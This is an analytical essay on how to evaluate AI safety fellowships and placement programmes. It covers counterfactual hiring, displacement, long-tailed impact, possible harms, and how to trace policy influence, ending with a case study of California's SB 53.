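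The headhunting service sends hiring managers lists of promising people. From 2023 to mid-2025 it ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements on which a search had some counterfactual effect, or about one for every 20 searches. A search used to take staff two to five hours. Even if every search had taken that long, each known placement would have taken about 40 to 100 hours of searching, so the service could be worthwhile even if each placement added only a small fraction of a worker.

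In its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours described 15 cases from that year as people taking roles that "otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled". It cited as evidence that the employer wasn't otherwise considering the person, who hadn't applied by another route. This is good evidence that the employer wouldn't otherwise have hired that person, and better evidence than asking the person. But it doesn't show that the role would have stayed empty, because the employer might have hired another candidate.

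A newer figure suggests that employers often do find someone else. De Santis (2026), in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, reports that the headhunting service has helped place more than 40 people since 2025 and searches a database of over 16,000 candidates. Yet roughly half of the people hired for the roles it works on were never in that database. The figure doesn't show how long those employers took to hire or how good their hires were.

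### What happens to the person who misses out

The formula so far counts only work at the original employer and leaves out what the runner-up does next. Suppose the runner-up goes to a second organisation and does work worth 80 units a year there. If that organisation would otherwise have hired someone worth 70, who now leaves the field, the two posts together produce 180 units a year instead of 160. If its post would otherwise have stayed empty, they produce 180 instead of 90. With a 50% chance that the programme caused the original hire, its expected contribution is 10 units a year in the first case and 45 in the second, compared with 5 when the evaluator counts only the original employer.

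The chain of moves ends when someone either fills a post that would have stayed empty or leaves the field. A programme can therefore add almost a whole worker even if its own participant was easy to replace, as long as there are more posts than suitable people. If posts are scarce, the programme mostly changes who gets them. The calculation should also subtract any useful work the participant would have done elsewhere.

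Little is known about where runners-up in AI safety go. High Impact Professionals lets employers recommend finalists they didn't hire. According to its 2025 memo *More sharing of top candidates*, more than 40 organisations had added over 200 people this way, but the charity had not yet heard of a hire that resulted. Most of these people were added that year, and the charity often hears about hires months or years late. The finalists may also have found jobs by other routes, which an evaluator could check by looking them up.

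In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues tested for displacement on a large scale in France, using a programme that helped young, educated job seekers find work. They randomly chose what share of eligible people in each of 235 local labour markets would be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), and then randomly chose the people. This let them compare people who got no help in areas where many others did with people in areas where nobody did.

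Crépon and colleagues found that after eight months, people offered job placement help were more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. But the gains didn't last, and they came partly at the expense of people without help, so there was very little net benefit. The harm to others was worst in weak labour markets and where job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. *Job placement and displacement* (2013), a summary by J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials, attributes much of this harm to places where competition for jobs was extreme.

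An invented example shows how an ordinary trial could miss this. In a town without the programme, 20 of 100 job seekers find stable work. In a similar town, 50 of 100 job seekers get help. Of those 50, 12 find stable work, compared with 9 of the other 50. A comparison within the second town shows a gain of 6 percentage points, or three extra jobs for the 50 people helped. But 21 people in that town found work, only one more than in the first town.

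Comparing a fellowship's participants with near-miss applicants has the same weakness. If a fellow takes a job that would have gone to a near-miss applicant, the fellow's success and the applicant's failure both widen the gap between the groups, though the field has gained nobody. However, the French trial measured whether people had stable jobs, not how well they did them. A fellowship that makes people much better at their work could still be valuable even if every job it led to would otherwise have gone to someone else.

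### Is the field short of people or posts?

There seem to be fewer posts for junior researchers than people to fill them. Żurek estimates that research fellowships produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, which is a lot for a field that employs a few thousand researchers. If the field employed 4,000 and grew by 25% in a year, it would add 1,000 posts, plus any that existing staff left. Some fellows do more than one programme or already have jobs, so competition would be less severe than these totals suggest.

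Money alone wouldn't create enough jobs, according to 23 interviews that MATS held with hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision suffers, so organisations choose people who need little help. Some larger organisations could have supervised more staff but had internal limits on headcount, and under a fixed limit, a person who is placed almost always takes a job that someone else would have filled.

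Kairos and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace for the field, argued in April 2026 that generalists such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders are much harder to find than researchers. Research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants, but often five or fewer meet the core requirements, which the two organisations define as general competence, commitment to the mission and knowledge of AI safety. They counted about seven fellowships that train people for these roles, with roughly 300 fellows a year. They were advertising a new programme for generalists at the time, and much of their evidence came from their own experience and conversations with about 30 senior leaders.

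Żurek's review of about three years of published material supports part of this picture. It found shortages of research managers, senior operations staff, grantmakers and researchers who can mentor others. She found only anecdotal evidence of a shortage of founders and leaders. She was least certain about policy and governance, where she found almost no recent public information on hiring needs. That category includes many of the posts that could influence government decisions.

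Long vacancies also don't establish whether a placement adds a worker or replaces one. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes one job that attracted 670 applications and an organisation that regularly found at least 20 candidates a round who seemed qualified to advance. Yet some jobs stayed unfilled for months. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, and some employers said they would rather leave a job unfilled than hire the wrong person. This suggests that some vacancies last because employers are cautious, in which case training more applicants would do little to fill them.

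A shortage of supervisors also makes some placements worth much more than others. Suppose hiring a research manager lets an organisation employ four junior researchers whom nobody else could supervise. If the post would have stayed empty, the hire adds five workers. If the runner-up would have taken the post and could have supervised three juniors, the hire adds one junior researcher, plus any difference between the two managers. A programme that moves experienced managers into the field may therefore add more workers with ten placements than a course for beginners adds with 50.

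### What programmes do for employers

Defenders of fellowships can accept that many participants are replaceable and still argue that fellowships benefit employers, for example by screening candidates. If an employer spends five minutes on each application, as some do, a first look at 670 applications takes 56 hours, before any interviews or work tests. A fellowship lets a mentor watch someone work for months. MATS found in its interviews that the strongest hiring signal was having worked with a candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who had.

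Part of what looks like a selection effect is useful to employers, because even a fellowship that taught its participants nothing could help employers find the best of them. That would be an expensive way to find people, and some employers told MATS that they would like four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many. Others thought three months was too short to tell who could work independently. An evaluator could estimate the benefit of this screening by asking employers what they would have spent to find the same person.

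Screening can also redistribute jobs without improving anyone's work. If an employer hires a former fellow over an equally good applicant because it recognizes the fellowship's name, the fellow gets a job the other applicant would have had. The field benefits only if the fellowship leads employers to better people or saves them time.

Filling a post sooner can matter more than which candidate fills it, as the invented example showed. Employers who worry about hiring the wrong person might also decide sooner if they have a reference they trust. Helping employers decide sooner could be the most useful thing a fellowship does where good candidates exist but posts stay empty.

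Founders can create jobs instead of competing for existing ones. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 founded AI safety organisations. A new organisation with ten staff doesn't necessarily add ten workers to the field, because some of them would have had similar jobs elsewhere and its grants might have gone to another group. But if it brings in new money or people who can supervise others, it eases the shortages of money and supervisors that make junior researchers replaceable.

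### Asking the hiring manager

The auditor of the 17 programmes suggested a survey short enough to send with every hire. It would ask the hiring manager who else was in the final group and what the organisation would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. The manager could choose from a few answers:

- hire the next candidate, whose work would be worth a stated percentage less;
- keep searching for a stated number of months;
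- leave the post empty or drop the role.

The best time to survey hiring managers is when the candidate accepts, before they have seen the candidate succeed or fail. The survey should cover every recent hire and not mention the programme under evaluation, so that managers have no reason to skew their answers in its favour. It could also include a question about whether the runner-up had a similar interest in AI risk, since employers may not consider this when they estimate job performance.

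Suppose 100 former fellows take jobs. Their managers say that without the fellow, they would have hired someone 10% less valuable immediately in 60 cases, hired such a person three months later in 25, and left the post empty for the year in 15. The average hire then adds about 29% of a fellow's yearly work in the first year (0.6 × 10% + 0.25 × 32.5% + 0.15 × 100%). If the fellowship had a 50% chance of causing each hire, the 100 placements add about 15 years of work. Just over half of that comes from the 15 posts that would have stayed empty, so the result depends heavily on whether managers are right about those posts.

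Managers may exaggerate, because few people like to think that their chosen candidate was easy to replace. An evaluator could check their answers against hiring rounds in which the first choice turned the job down. If employers in those rounds left only 5% of posts empty and filled 70% with the runner-up at once, the 100 placements would add about 10 years of work instead of 15.

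## How a few exceptional careers change the result

Most of the calculations so far give every placement about the same value. Many people who run or fund these programmes think impact is long-tailed, meaning that a few people account for much of the total.

If a few exceptional careers account for much of the impact, each way of measuring it has a different weakness. A placement count gives the founder of an important organisation the same weight as an intern. A survey may miss the one person who matters most. A study of applicants near the admission threshold may not include anyone exceptional. Experts can study a handful of careers closely, but they also have to decide which careers were exceptional, and that decision is hard to check.

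### One person in 60

Suppose a fellowship has 60 participants, of whom 59 do work worth 1 unit each and one does work worth 59. The true total is 118, and one person accounts for half of it. An evaluator surveys the cohort, hears from a random 46% (the response rate in MATS's 2024 survey), and estimates the cohort's total by dividing the respondents' total by 0.46.

| | Chance | Average total among respondents | Estimate for the cohort |
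|---|---|---|---|
| The exceptional person doesn't reply | 54% | 27.6 | 60 |
| The exceptional person replies | 46% | 85.6 | 186 |

The estimates would average 118 over many surveys, so the method isn't biased. But a single survey gives either about half the true figure or more than one and a half times it. Two identical fellowships could appear to differ threefold if the exceptional person replied in only one of them. With a 90% response rate, the estimate would be about 124 nine times out of ten and 60 otherwise.

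It is safer to look up all 60 people first, study anyone who stands out, and use a sample only for the rest. This still depends on recognising who stands out, and someone who founded an organisation is easier to spot than someone who gave a minister good advice in private.

### How much of the tail is measured?

The most detailed figures come from the 2017 review by 80,000 Hours. Staff valued plan changes in "donor dollars", meaning the extra money donors would have had to give to their next best option to do as much good. They valued the top ten cases individually, usually with estimates from at least two outsiders. For the roughly 1,500 changes rated 1, they valued a random sample of ten and scaled up the result.

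| Plan changes | Estimated value | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The top case | $20.0 million | 36% |
| The next nine | $15.2 million | 27% |
| 90 others rated 10 | $9.0 million | 16% |
| About 1,500 rated 1 | $10.5 million | 19% |
| About 1,600 rated 0.1 | $1.1 million | 2% |

On these estimates, 0.3% of the people account for 63% of the value. 80,000 Hours says it examines the top plan changes in more depth than the rest because the value is so concentrated.

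The number of changes comes from records, but their values are mostly judgement. Staff's 80% range for the top case ran from $0.7 million to $60 million. If every other figure stayed the same, that range would put the person's share of the total anywhere from 2% to 63%. Staff thought that a year earlier they would have valued the same case at about $3 million. Only $10.2 million of the top ten's $35.2 million came from work or donations that had already happened, and the rest was a forecast.

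The valuations also relied heavily on a survey in which about 30 leaders in effective altruism put prices on staff time. 80,000 Hours later wrote that it should have been more sceptical of that survey, partly because it had given too little thought to how much senior staff time new recruits take up. Even if staff overvalued the top ten people fourfold and valued everyone else correctly, those ten would still account for 30% of the total.

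Organisations founded by alumni are the other main evidence. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. He told Bergal that the fellowship gave him time to develop a research agenda and run experiments, and that he found excellent founding colleagues there. An evaluator can confirm that Apollo Research exists and look up its staff and publications, but must rely on Hobbhahn's judgement that it would not exist without MATS, and on someone else's judgement of how much good it does. Hobbhahn also credits personal grants, people who encouraged him to try, and the donors who provided Apollo's starting capital.

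About a tenth of MATS's pre-2025 alumni have founded an organisation, so founding one doesn't by itself make someone exceptional. An evaluator still has to judge which of these organisations matter most.

### Do near-miss studies leave out the people who matter?

The person who rates applicants for ML4Good thinks its bootcamps exist mainly for their three best participants, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. The weakest person admitted closely resembles the strongest person rejected, but no rejected applicant resembles the top three. A study of applicants near the threshold would therefore miss the participants ML4Good most wants to help.

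This objection assumes that programmes can spot exceptional people when they apply. The rater could not recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted who ended up in the top tenth. But a bootcamp of 15 has only one or two people in its bottom tenth, so the rater has had few chances to see this happen. The senior researcher who looked back at 60 junior colleagues, however, found that one of the two who did best had at first seemed below average.

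The auditor of the 17 programmes replied that a long tail is a reason to study the threshold. The most impressive applicants are also the most likely to find a job in AI safety without help, so they may achieve a great deal while the programme changes little for them. The auditor argued that a funder deciding on expansion needs to know the effect at the threshold, but conceded that this may not be the best evidence on whether the programme should exist.

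Suppose each of the 59 ordinary participants in the invented cohort had a 70% chance of doing the same work without the programme. The programme then adds 17.7 units through them (59 × 0.3). Its effect through the exceptional person depends on how likely that person was to do the same work anyway, which the two sides disagree about.

| Chance that the exceptional person would have done the same work anyway | Units added through that person | Share of the programme's effect |
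|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.0 | 14% |
| 70% | 17.7 | 50% |
| 30% | 41.3 | 70% |

Neither side has measured this chance. The auditor is probably right about whether strong applicants enter the field, but what they do there also matters. Hobbhahn had studied machine learning to prepare for AI safety work, and had a grant to do safety research, before he joined MATS. He would very likely have worked in the field anyway, so a study that recorded only whether he had a safety job 18 months later would have found no effect. If his account is right, the study would have missed MATS's role in the founding of Apollo.

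A head start can also be worth far more for an exceptional person. If the 59 units are spread evenly over ten years of work, one extra year adds 5.9 units, as much as bringing in almost six ordinary participants who would otherwise have stayed out of the field.

An evaluator could try to fix this by measuring the value of people's work instead of their jobs, but a long tail makes that very hard. For two equal groups, the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect is about

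2.8 × s × √(2/n)

where n is the number of people in each group and s is the standard deviation of impact. In the invented cohort, s is 7.4 units. With 200 people in each group, the smallest detectable difference is about 2.1 units, which is more than the average participant's entire impact (just under 2). Such a study would probably miss a programme responsible for half of everything its participants achieved.

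Comparison groups are therefore better for measuring a programme's effect on jobs than its effect on total impact, because job outcomes vary less between participants. For the top few participants, an evaluator has to rely on detailed case studies instead. These could compare them with strong applicants who turned down a place, although many may have declined because they had a better offer.

### When the exception does harm

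If the exceptional person in the cohort did 59 units of harm instead of good, the cohort's total impact would be zero, but its placement rate would still be 100%.

Before Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in late 2022, 80,000 Hours presented him on its website as a positive example of earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. It also interviewed him on its podcast. Levine (2026), in *FTX Does Some Effective Altruism*, describes FTX as wildly lucrative before it ended in bankruptcy and fraud charges. In 2021, an evaluator who scored careers by the money they could raise for charity would probably have placed Bankman-Fried near the top.

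80,000 Hours says it deeply regrets featuring him so prominently. It removed most references to him from its site and reports that it now does more to vet the people whose stories it features. Vetting can catch warning signs, but some harm becomes visible only years later, so an evaluator also needs to correct old scores.

Harm can be much less public. In a one-to-one call before 2019, an adviser at 80,000 Hours was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The person they advised published research to advance their career, which would have counted as a success in a tally of careers and publications. The person later regretted publishing it because they thought it might help lay the groundwork for dangerous technologies.

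Bergal writes that programmes like those she funds can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas to a wide audience, putting off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or giving power to people who make the field worse. Her best guess is that work by groups focused on global catastrophic risks has been very positive overall, even counting what Bankman-Fried did. She says she has heard several arguments against this view but doesn't discuss them or set out the assessment behind her own, so readers can't tell how much harm she allowed for. She suggests judging programmes one at a time, which matters because the total can be positive even if some programmes do harm.

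### Are jobs at AI companies successes?

For AI safety programmes, the largest disagreement about harm concerns people who go to work for the companies building advanced AI. Bergal's examples of people with high-impact jobs include Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI. A commenter on her essay hoped that recent recruitment would bring these companies few new employees, and called that "a plus not a minus".

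Participants in the forum thread *agrippa's shortform* had a similar argument. One found it hard to imagine what a safety-minded researcher on the Manhattan Project could have done to reduce the risk from nuclear weapons. Another praised safety-conscious staff for setting up safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. An evaluator can easily confirm that the teams were set up, but to score the jobs, the evaluator also has to judge whether the teams made the companies' AI safer or mainly helped the companies build it.

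Programmes may also speed up AI progress if people leave safety work for AI capabilities work, which MATS calls a real and important concern in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. In a comment on Bergal's essay, someone from MATS put the ratio of its alumni in safety jobs to those in capabilities jobs at 8 to 1. The same person guessed that one new safety researcher would make up for about 100 new capabilities researchers.

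Another commenter explained the reasoning with invented numbers. If a field has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each group improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. This reasoning assumes that the ratio is what matters. But the change also increases the capabilities workforce by 5%, and if that brings dangerous AI sooner, it could do more harm than the extra safety researchers can offset.

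### Scores that can fall below zero

The simplest way to allow for harm is to give some placements a negative score. Suppose a programme places 50 people in safety jobs outside AI companies, 30 on the companies' safety teams and 10 in capabilities jobs. This matches the 8 to 1 ratio of safety to capabilities jobs, but the split between the first two groups is invented. Each job in the first group scores 1.

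| Evaluator's view | Score for each safety-team job | Score for each capabilities job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams help, and capabilities work does no harm | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Safety teams help, and capabilities work does equal harm | 1 | −1 | 70 |
| Safety teams make no difference | 0 | −1 | 40 |
| Safety teams do more harm than good | −1 | −1 | 10 |
| Safety teams help, but capabilities work does ten times as much harm | 1 | −10 | −20 |

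If the programme publishes the number of people in each group, readers can apply their own scores. A single placement rate of 89% (80 of 90) does not show these numbers.

Negative scores are useful only if evaluators look for harm. In its 2017 estimates, 80,000 Hours entered three question marks for the value of negative plan changes. It began tracking them in 2018 and listed four rated −1 and one rated −10. Together, these equal 0.2% of the roughly 6,300 positive points. The organisation said it had probably missed many cases. One undiscovered case rated −1,000 would have cancelled about 16% of the positive total.

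The usual surveys often miss the people most likely to know about harm, such as colleagues and rejected applicants. For example, 80,000 Hours knew that some people it had turned down for coaching were put off effective altruism as a result, but a survey of the people it had coached would not reach them.

An evaluator can also give each major case a range that extends below zero. In 2017, 80,000 Hours did this for two of its top ten plan changes. Its best guess was $3 million for one, with a low estimate of minus $300,000, and $1 million for the other, with a low estimate of minus $200,000. Ranges like these show donors that an apparent success could turn out to have done harm. But the low estimates were small compared with the best guesses, and an evaluator should ask whether someone with enough influence to do $3 million worth of good could also do as much harm.

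## Can a decision be traced to the person who held the post?

A former fellow who advises a minister on AI may have changed the government's policy, or may have held the post while other people decided it. Career surveys and placement counts can't separate these cases because they record only the jobs people get. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about how to tell whether someone changed a decision.

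### Three ways to measure influence

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that power in the US lay in the top posts of large corporations, the armed forces and the federal government. An evaluator who follows Mills lists the posts that carry authority and looks up who holds them, much as one would for a placement count. This takes little work and is easy to repeat, but it measures the power that comes with a post, not whether the holder used it. It also misses people who have influence without holding office, such as a minister's trusted friend.

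Floyd Hunter relied on reputation instead. For *Community Power Structure* (1953), a study of Atlanta, he collected the names of more than 175 prominent people and asked 14 local judges to pick the most influential. He concluded that a small group, mostly business leaders, set the city's policy. This method can identify the minister's friend, but the judges may repeat what they have heard from each other. Someone well known in AI safety could get credit for decisions they had nothing to do with.

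Robert Dahl objected that neither Mills nor Hunter had examined who prevailed in actual decisions. For *Who Governs?* (1961), he studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, about urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. He recorded whose proposals won or failed and who blocked other people's proposals, then counted each person's successes and defeats. He found that mostly different people prevailed in different areas.

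Dahl's method comes closest to what an evaluator of placements needs, but an adviser can have a good record without having much influence. Suppose one adviser backs ten proposals and the ministry adopts nine, eight of which it would have adopted anyway. Another backs ten and the ministry adopts only three, but it wouldn't otherwise have considered any of them. The first adviser has three times as many successes but changed only one decision, while the second changed three.

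Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz raised a different objection in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), which is that people also use power to keep a matter from coming up for decision. In one of their examples, a professor resolves to criticise a policy at a faculty meeting, then stays silent for fear of seeming disloyal or finding no support. Nobody votes, so there is no decision to score using Dahl's method. Similarly, an adviser might talk a minister out of a dangerous project before anyone has written it down.

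Critics replied that researchers can't study everything that didn't happen. Matthew Crenson answered them in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing similar places. East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, both had dirty air, but East Chicago adopted controls in 1949 and Gary only in 1962. Crenson attributed much of Gary's delay to the reputation of U.S. Steel, which dominated the town and hardly had to campaign against controls. An evaluator could likewise compare ministries that had an adviser on advanced AI with similar ones that didn't, and look for issues that came up in only one group.

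### Leaders who died in office

Economists have had more success at isolating the effect of individuals by finding cases where chance decides who holds a post. Comparing good and bad periods under different leaders isn't enough, because events also influence who leads. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* cites evidence that coups are less likely when growth is good and that US presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession.

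Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter*, they found 77 such leaders and had enough data on 57. They compared economic growth in the three to seven years before each death with growth in the same number of years after it. If leaders made no difference, growth should have shifted no more around these deaths than at other times.

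The results imply that a national leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual economic growth, enough to make an economy about 16% larger after ten years than it would otherwise be. The effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints.

The study's main limitation is that it tests whether leaders matter in general, not how much any particular leader mattered. Growth varies for many other reasons, so a boom after one death could be a coincidence. A new leader may also bring in new ministers, whose effect the study can't separate from the leader's own. For AI, the difference between autocracies and democracies suggests that evaluators should expect a person with wide discretion, such as the head of an AI company, to have a larger individual effect than an adviser whose work needs several people's approval.

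### Judges who took an economics course

The best evidence on training people already in their posts comes from American courts. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) studies the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, an intensive course that trained almost half of federal judges between 1976 and 1999. It compares the same judges' decisions before and after they attended, which controls for any fixed differences between judges who attended and judges who didn't.

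The comparison could still mislead if judges signed up just as their views were changing anyway. Ash and colleagues argue that this was a small problem, because the course was popular with judges of all backgrounds, regularly had more applicants than places, and admitted applicants first come, first served. After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions and ruled more conservatively in economics cases. They ruled against regulatory agencies more often, were more lenient in antitrust cases, and imposed more and longer prison sentences.

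In a 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues estimated the difference in sentences at 20%, or ten months, after the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion in *United States v. Booker* (2005). This is weaker evidence than the before-and-after comparisons. All the judges in the study had already taken the course or missed it by the time of the ruling, so the estimate depends on comparing different judges.

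Henry Manne, who founded the course, claimed that its effect was diffuse and that it didn't directly affect how judges decided cases, according to In These Times' *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative*. If Ash and colleagues are right, a two- to three-week course changed important decisions by more than its founder acknowledged. This is encouraging for anyone who runs short courses for officials. But the study can't show whether the decisions got better, because that depends on one's views about antitrust and prison sentences.

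### Officials chosen by lottery

In Pakistan, a lottery decided which officials received training. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Chen and Naseer, 2023) studied "deputy ministers", unelected officials who advise the prime minister, president and cabinet. The training used *Mastering 'Metrics*, a book about how to tell causes from correlations.

Mehmood (2022) reports that trained officials scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in national exams on research methods and public policy, which would move an average official to between the 69th and 79th percentiles. The value they said they placed on quantitative evidence rose by 1.32 standard deviations, and a measure of their commissioning of randomised trials rose by 300%. Six months later, according to a World Bank blog post, the researchers gave officials a policy decision and, before showing them any causal evidence,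 asked how much they would pay for it. The researchers also checked for a possible side effect and found that trained officials were no less likely to choose a field trip to an orphanage or a poor school over one to hear senior civil servants.

This is the strongest design of the three because the lottery removed selection effects, but its outcomes are the furthest from real decisions. Officials who have just taken a course on evidence know what answer the researchers hope for, and in an exercise set by researchers, there is no minister who wants something else. Chen and colleagues registered two experiments to test, among other things, whether training increases the use of tax policies backed by causal evidence. A change in the taxes the government actually collects would be much more convincing.

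### Why a single AI adviser is harder to study

| Study | What chance decided, at least in part | What researchers could compare |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Olken | When a leader died | Growth before and after 57 deaths |
| Ash and colleagues | When a judge got a place on the course | Many rulings by the same judge |
| Mehmood and colleagues | Which officials received training | The same tests for both groups |

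A typical AI policy post has none of these advantages. A ministry often creates the post because it has started to take AI seriously, so its policy would probably have changed anyway. The adviser makes each decision with colleagues, and few decisions are alike.

The formula for how many people a comparison needs also applies to decisions. If a judge rules for the government in about half of cases, the smallest shift that 200 rulings before a course and 200 after can reliably detect is 14 percentage points. For an adviser who makes two major decisions before a course and two after, it would be 140 points. Since no shift can exceed 100 points, even a complete reversal wouldn't be reliable evidence.

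Studying many similar posts together would make their effect easier to measure. A fellowship with enough candidates for 100 legislators' offices could choose those offices by lottery from 200 that wanted a fellow, then compare how many legislators with and without a fellow introduced a bill on AI safety. This comparison could reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points. It would be a good test of the fellowship, but it wouldn't show which fellows had made the difference, and the method wouldn't work for a post that exists in only one place.

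### Testing rival explanations

Political scientists use process tracing to explain one-off decisions. The evaluator lists the possible explanations for a decision, works out what evidence to expect if each were true, and looks for evidence that fits one explanation much better than the others.

Stephen Van Evera named the most useful kinds of test. A claim must pass a "hoop test" to survive, but passing doesn't prove it. For example, an adviser who claims credit for a clause in a law must have suggested it before it appeared in a draft. "Smoking gun" evidence, such as an email in which the drafter writes, "I had planned to leave this out, but you've persuaded me," would nearly prove the claim, though a true claim can easily lack it.

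Probability theory explains why the two kinds of evidence work differently. The rule for updating a belief is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

The table uses invented numbers and starts from a 30% probability that the adviser was responsible for the clause, which is odds of 0.43.

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim if found | Probability if not found |
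|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser suggested the clause before it was drafted | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Drafter's email says the adviser changed their mind | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

An early suggestion from the adviser barely strengthens the claim, because advisers suggest many things that drafters already intend to do. If the adviser made no early suggestion, though, the claim is very unlikely to be true. The email recording a change of mind would strongly support the claim, but its absence would barely weaken it, since most people who change their minds don't put it in writing.

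The percentages are judgements, and reasonable people will choose different ones. Suppose drafters often flatter advisers out of politeness, and the chance of such an email when the claim is false is 5% instead of 1%. Finding the email then raises the probability to only 63%. Evaluators should also distinguish evidence that doesn't exist from evidence they can't see. If a government won't release any emails, failing to find this one is barely evidence against the claim.

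### Being part of the cause

Most large decisions have several causes, so asking whether one person was responsible may be the wrong question. John Mayne, an evaluation specialist, developed contribution analysis to assess whether a programme was plausibly one of the causes of a result. The evaluator first writes down how the programme should have led to the result, then gathers evidence on each step and tries to strengthen or correct the weakest parts of the explanation.

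Under Mayne's approach, an evaluator can reasonably claim that an adviser contributed if four things hold:

- There was a plausible way for the adviser's work to affect the decision.
- The adviser actually did the work.
- The intermediate steps happened, such as a minister reading the advice and raising it with colleagues.
- The evaluator has considered other influences and either ruled them out or acknowledged their part.

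Contribution analysis suits government, where an adviser rarely acts alone. But its standard is easier to meet than a counterfactual one. Ash Carter's report on the Soviet arsenal would probably pass, even though the senators he briefed were already working on a similar plan. The method also doesn't measure how much each person contributed or establish whether a replacement would have given the same advice.

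Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* describes a woman who hadn't realised that US states had senators, but who went to see one about AI and worked out her pitch on the way to his office. A few months later, she heard that he had taken her words to heart. The blog presents this as part of the story behind SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. The order of events, from the meeting to the senator's interest to the bill, makes it plausible that she contributed. To go further, an evaluator would need to know whether he was already interested before they met and how many other people had made the same case.

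### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 but signed a narrower successor, SB 53, a year later. The new law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It also requires developers to report serious incidents, and it protects some whistleblowers. SB 53 has an unusually detailed public record, which makes it a good test of how far an outsider can trace a decision.

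SB 53's formal author is State Senator Scott Wiener, according to *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025). An analysis for the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the bill's "source": Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The same groups sponsored an earlier version, which dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Wiener added most of the other provisions in July 2025.

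By then Newsom had expert advice to draw on. After the 2024 veto, he had asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on the most advanced AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's conclusions in June. It took no position on any bill but recommended principles for lawmakers. In a July press release, Encode AI (2025) said Wiener's amendments would turn the group's recommendations into law.

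The table compares the group's advice with two later versions of the bill, using analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| Subject | Working group, June | Bill with the committee's July amendments | Final law, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | More public information about safety practices | Large developers must publish a plan | Large developers must publish a plan |
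| Incident reports | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users | Developers must report within 15 days; the public may report | Same deadline, but fewer kinds of incident count |
| Outside checks | More assessment by independent third parties | Annual audits from 2030 | No required audits |
| Whistleblowing by contractors | Benefits and costs, with no firm recommendation | Protected | Not protected |
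| Developer's revenue | Caution about general thresholds based on a company's size | Over $100 million | Over $500 million for the strictest duties |

The first two rows are consistent with the working group having influenced the law, but that claim has only passed a hoop test, because Wiener could have written similar clauses if the group had never met. SB 1047 had already included safety plans, and New York's legislature had passed a bill with safety plans and incident reports before the July amendments. Anthropic and other companies were also publishing safety plans voluntarily.

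The evidence is stronger for audits. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill lacked an audit requirement, quoted the working group at length on independent assessment, and recorded that Wiener had agreed to add one. But the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wrote two other bills on AI auditing, so she may have wanted audits anyway and cited the experts in support. The requirement was dropped in September, so the group's best-documented influence on the bill had no effect on the law.

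Lawmakers went against the group's advice on revenue. The committee noted that Anthropic had recently used the $100 million figure in its own transparency proposal. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, reports that the lighter duties for companies under $500 million came partly at the tech industry's request.

### The edits nobody has claimed

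Many of the most important changes came on 5 September. Among other things, they removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A spokesman for Wiener attributed the late changes to discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. But Wiener's office wouldn't identify who was involved in particular edits, the San Francisco Public Press reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

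When the San Francisco Public Press asked for legislative records, it received letters to committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, which the law allows the legislature to withhold. The legislature doesn't publish who edits a bill, and Wiener said he couldn't recall the details. The best account of the whistleblower change comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, who said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about leaks of trade secrets and bad publicity. Gandhi had helped sponsor the bill and was well placed to know, but he didn't say who had proposed the new wording.

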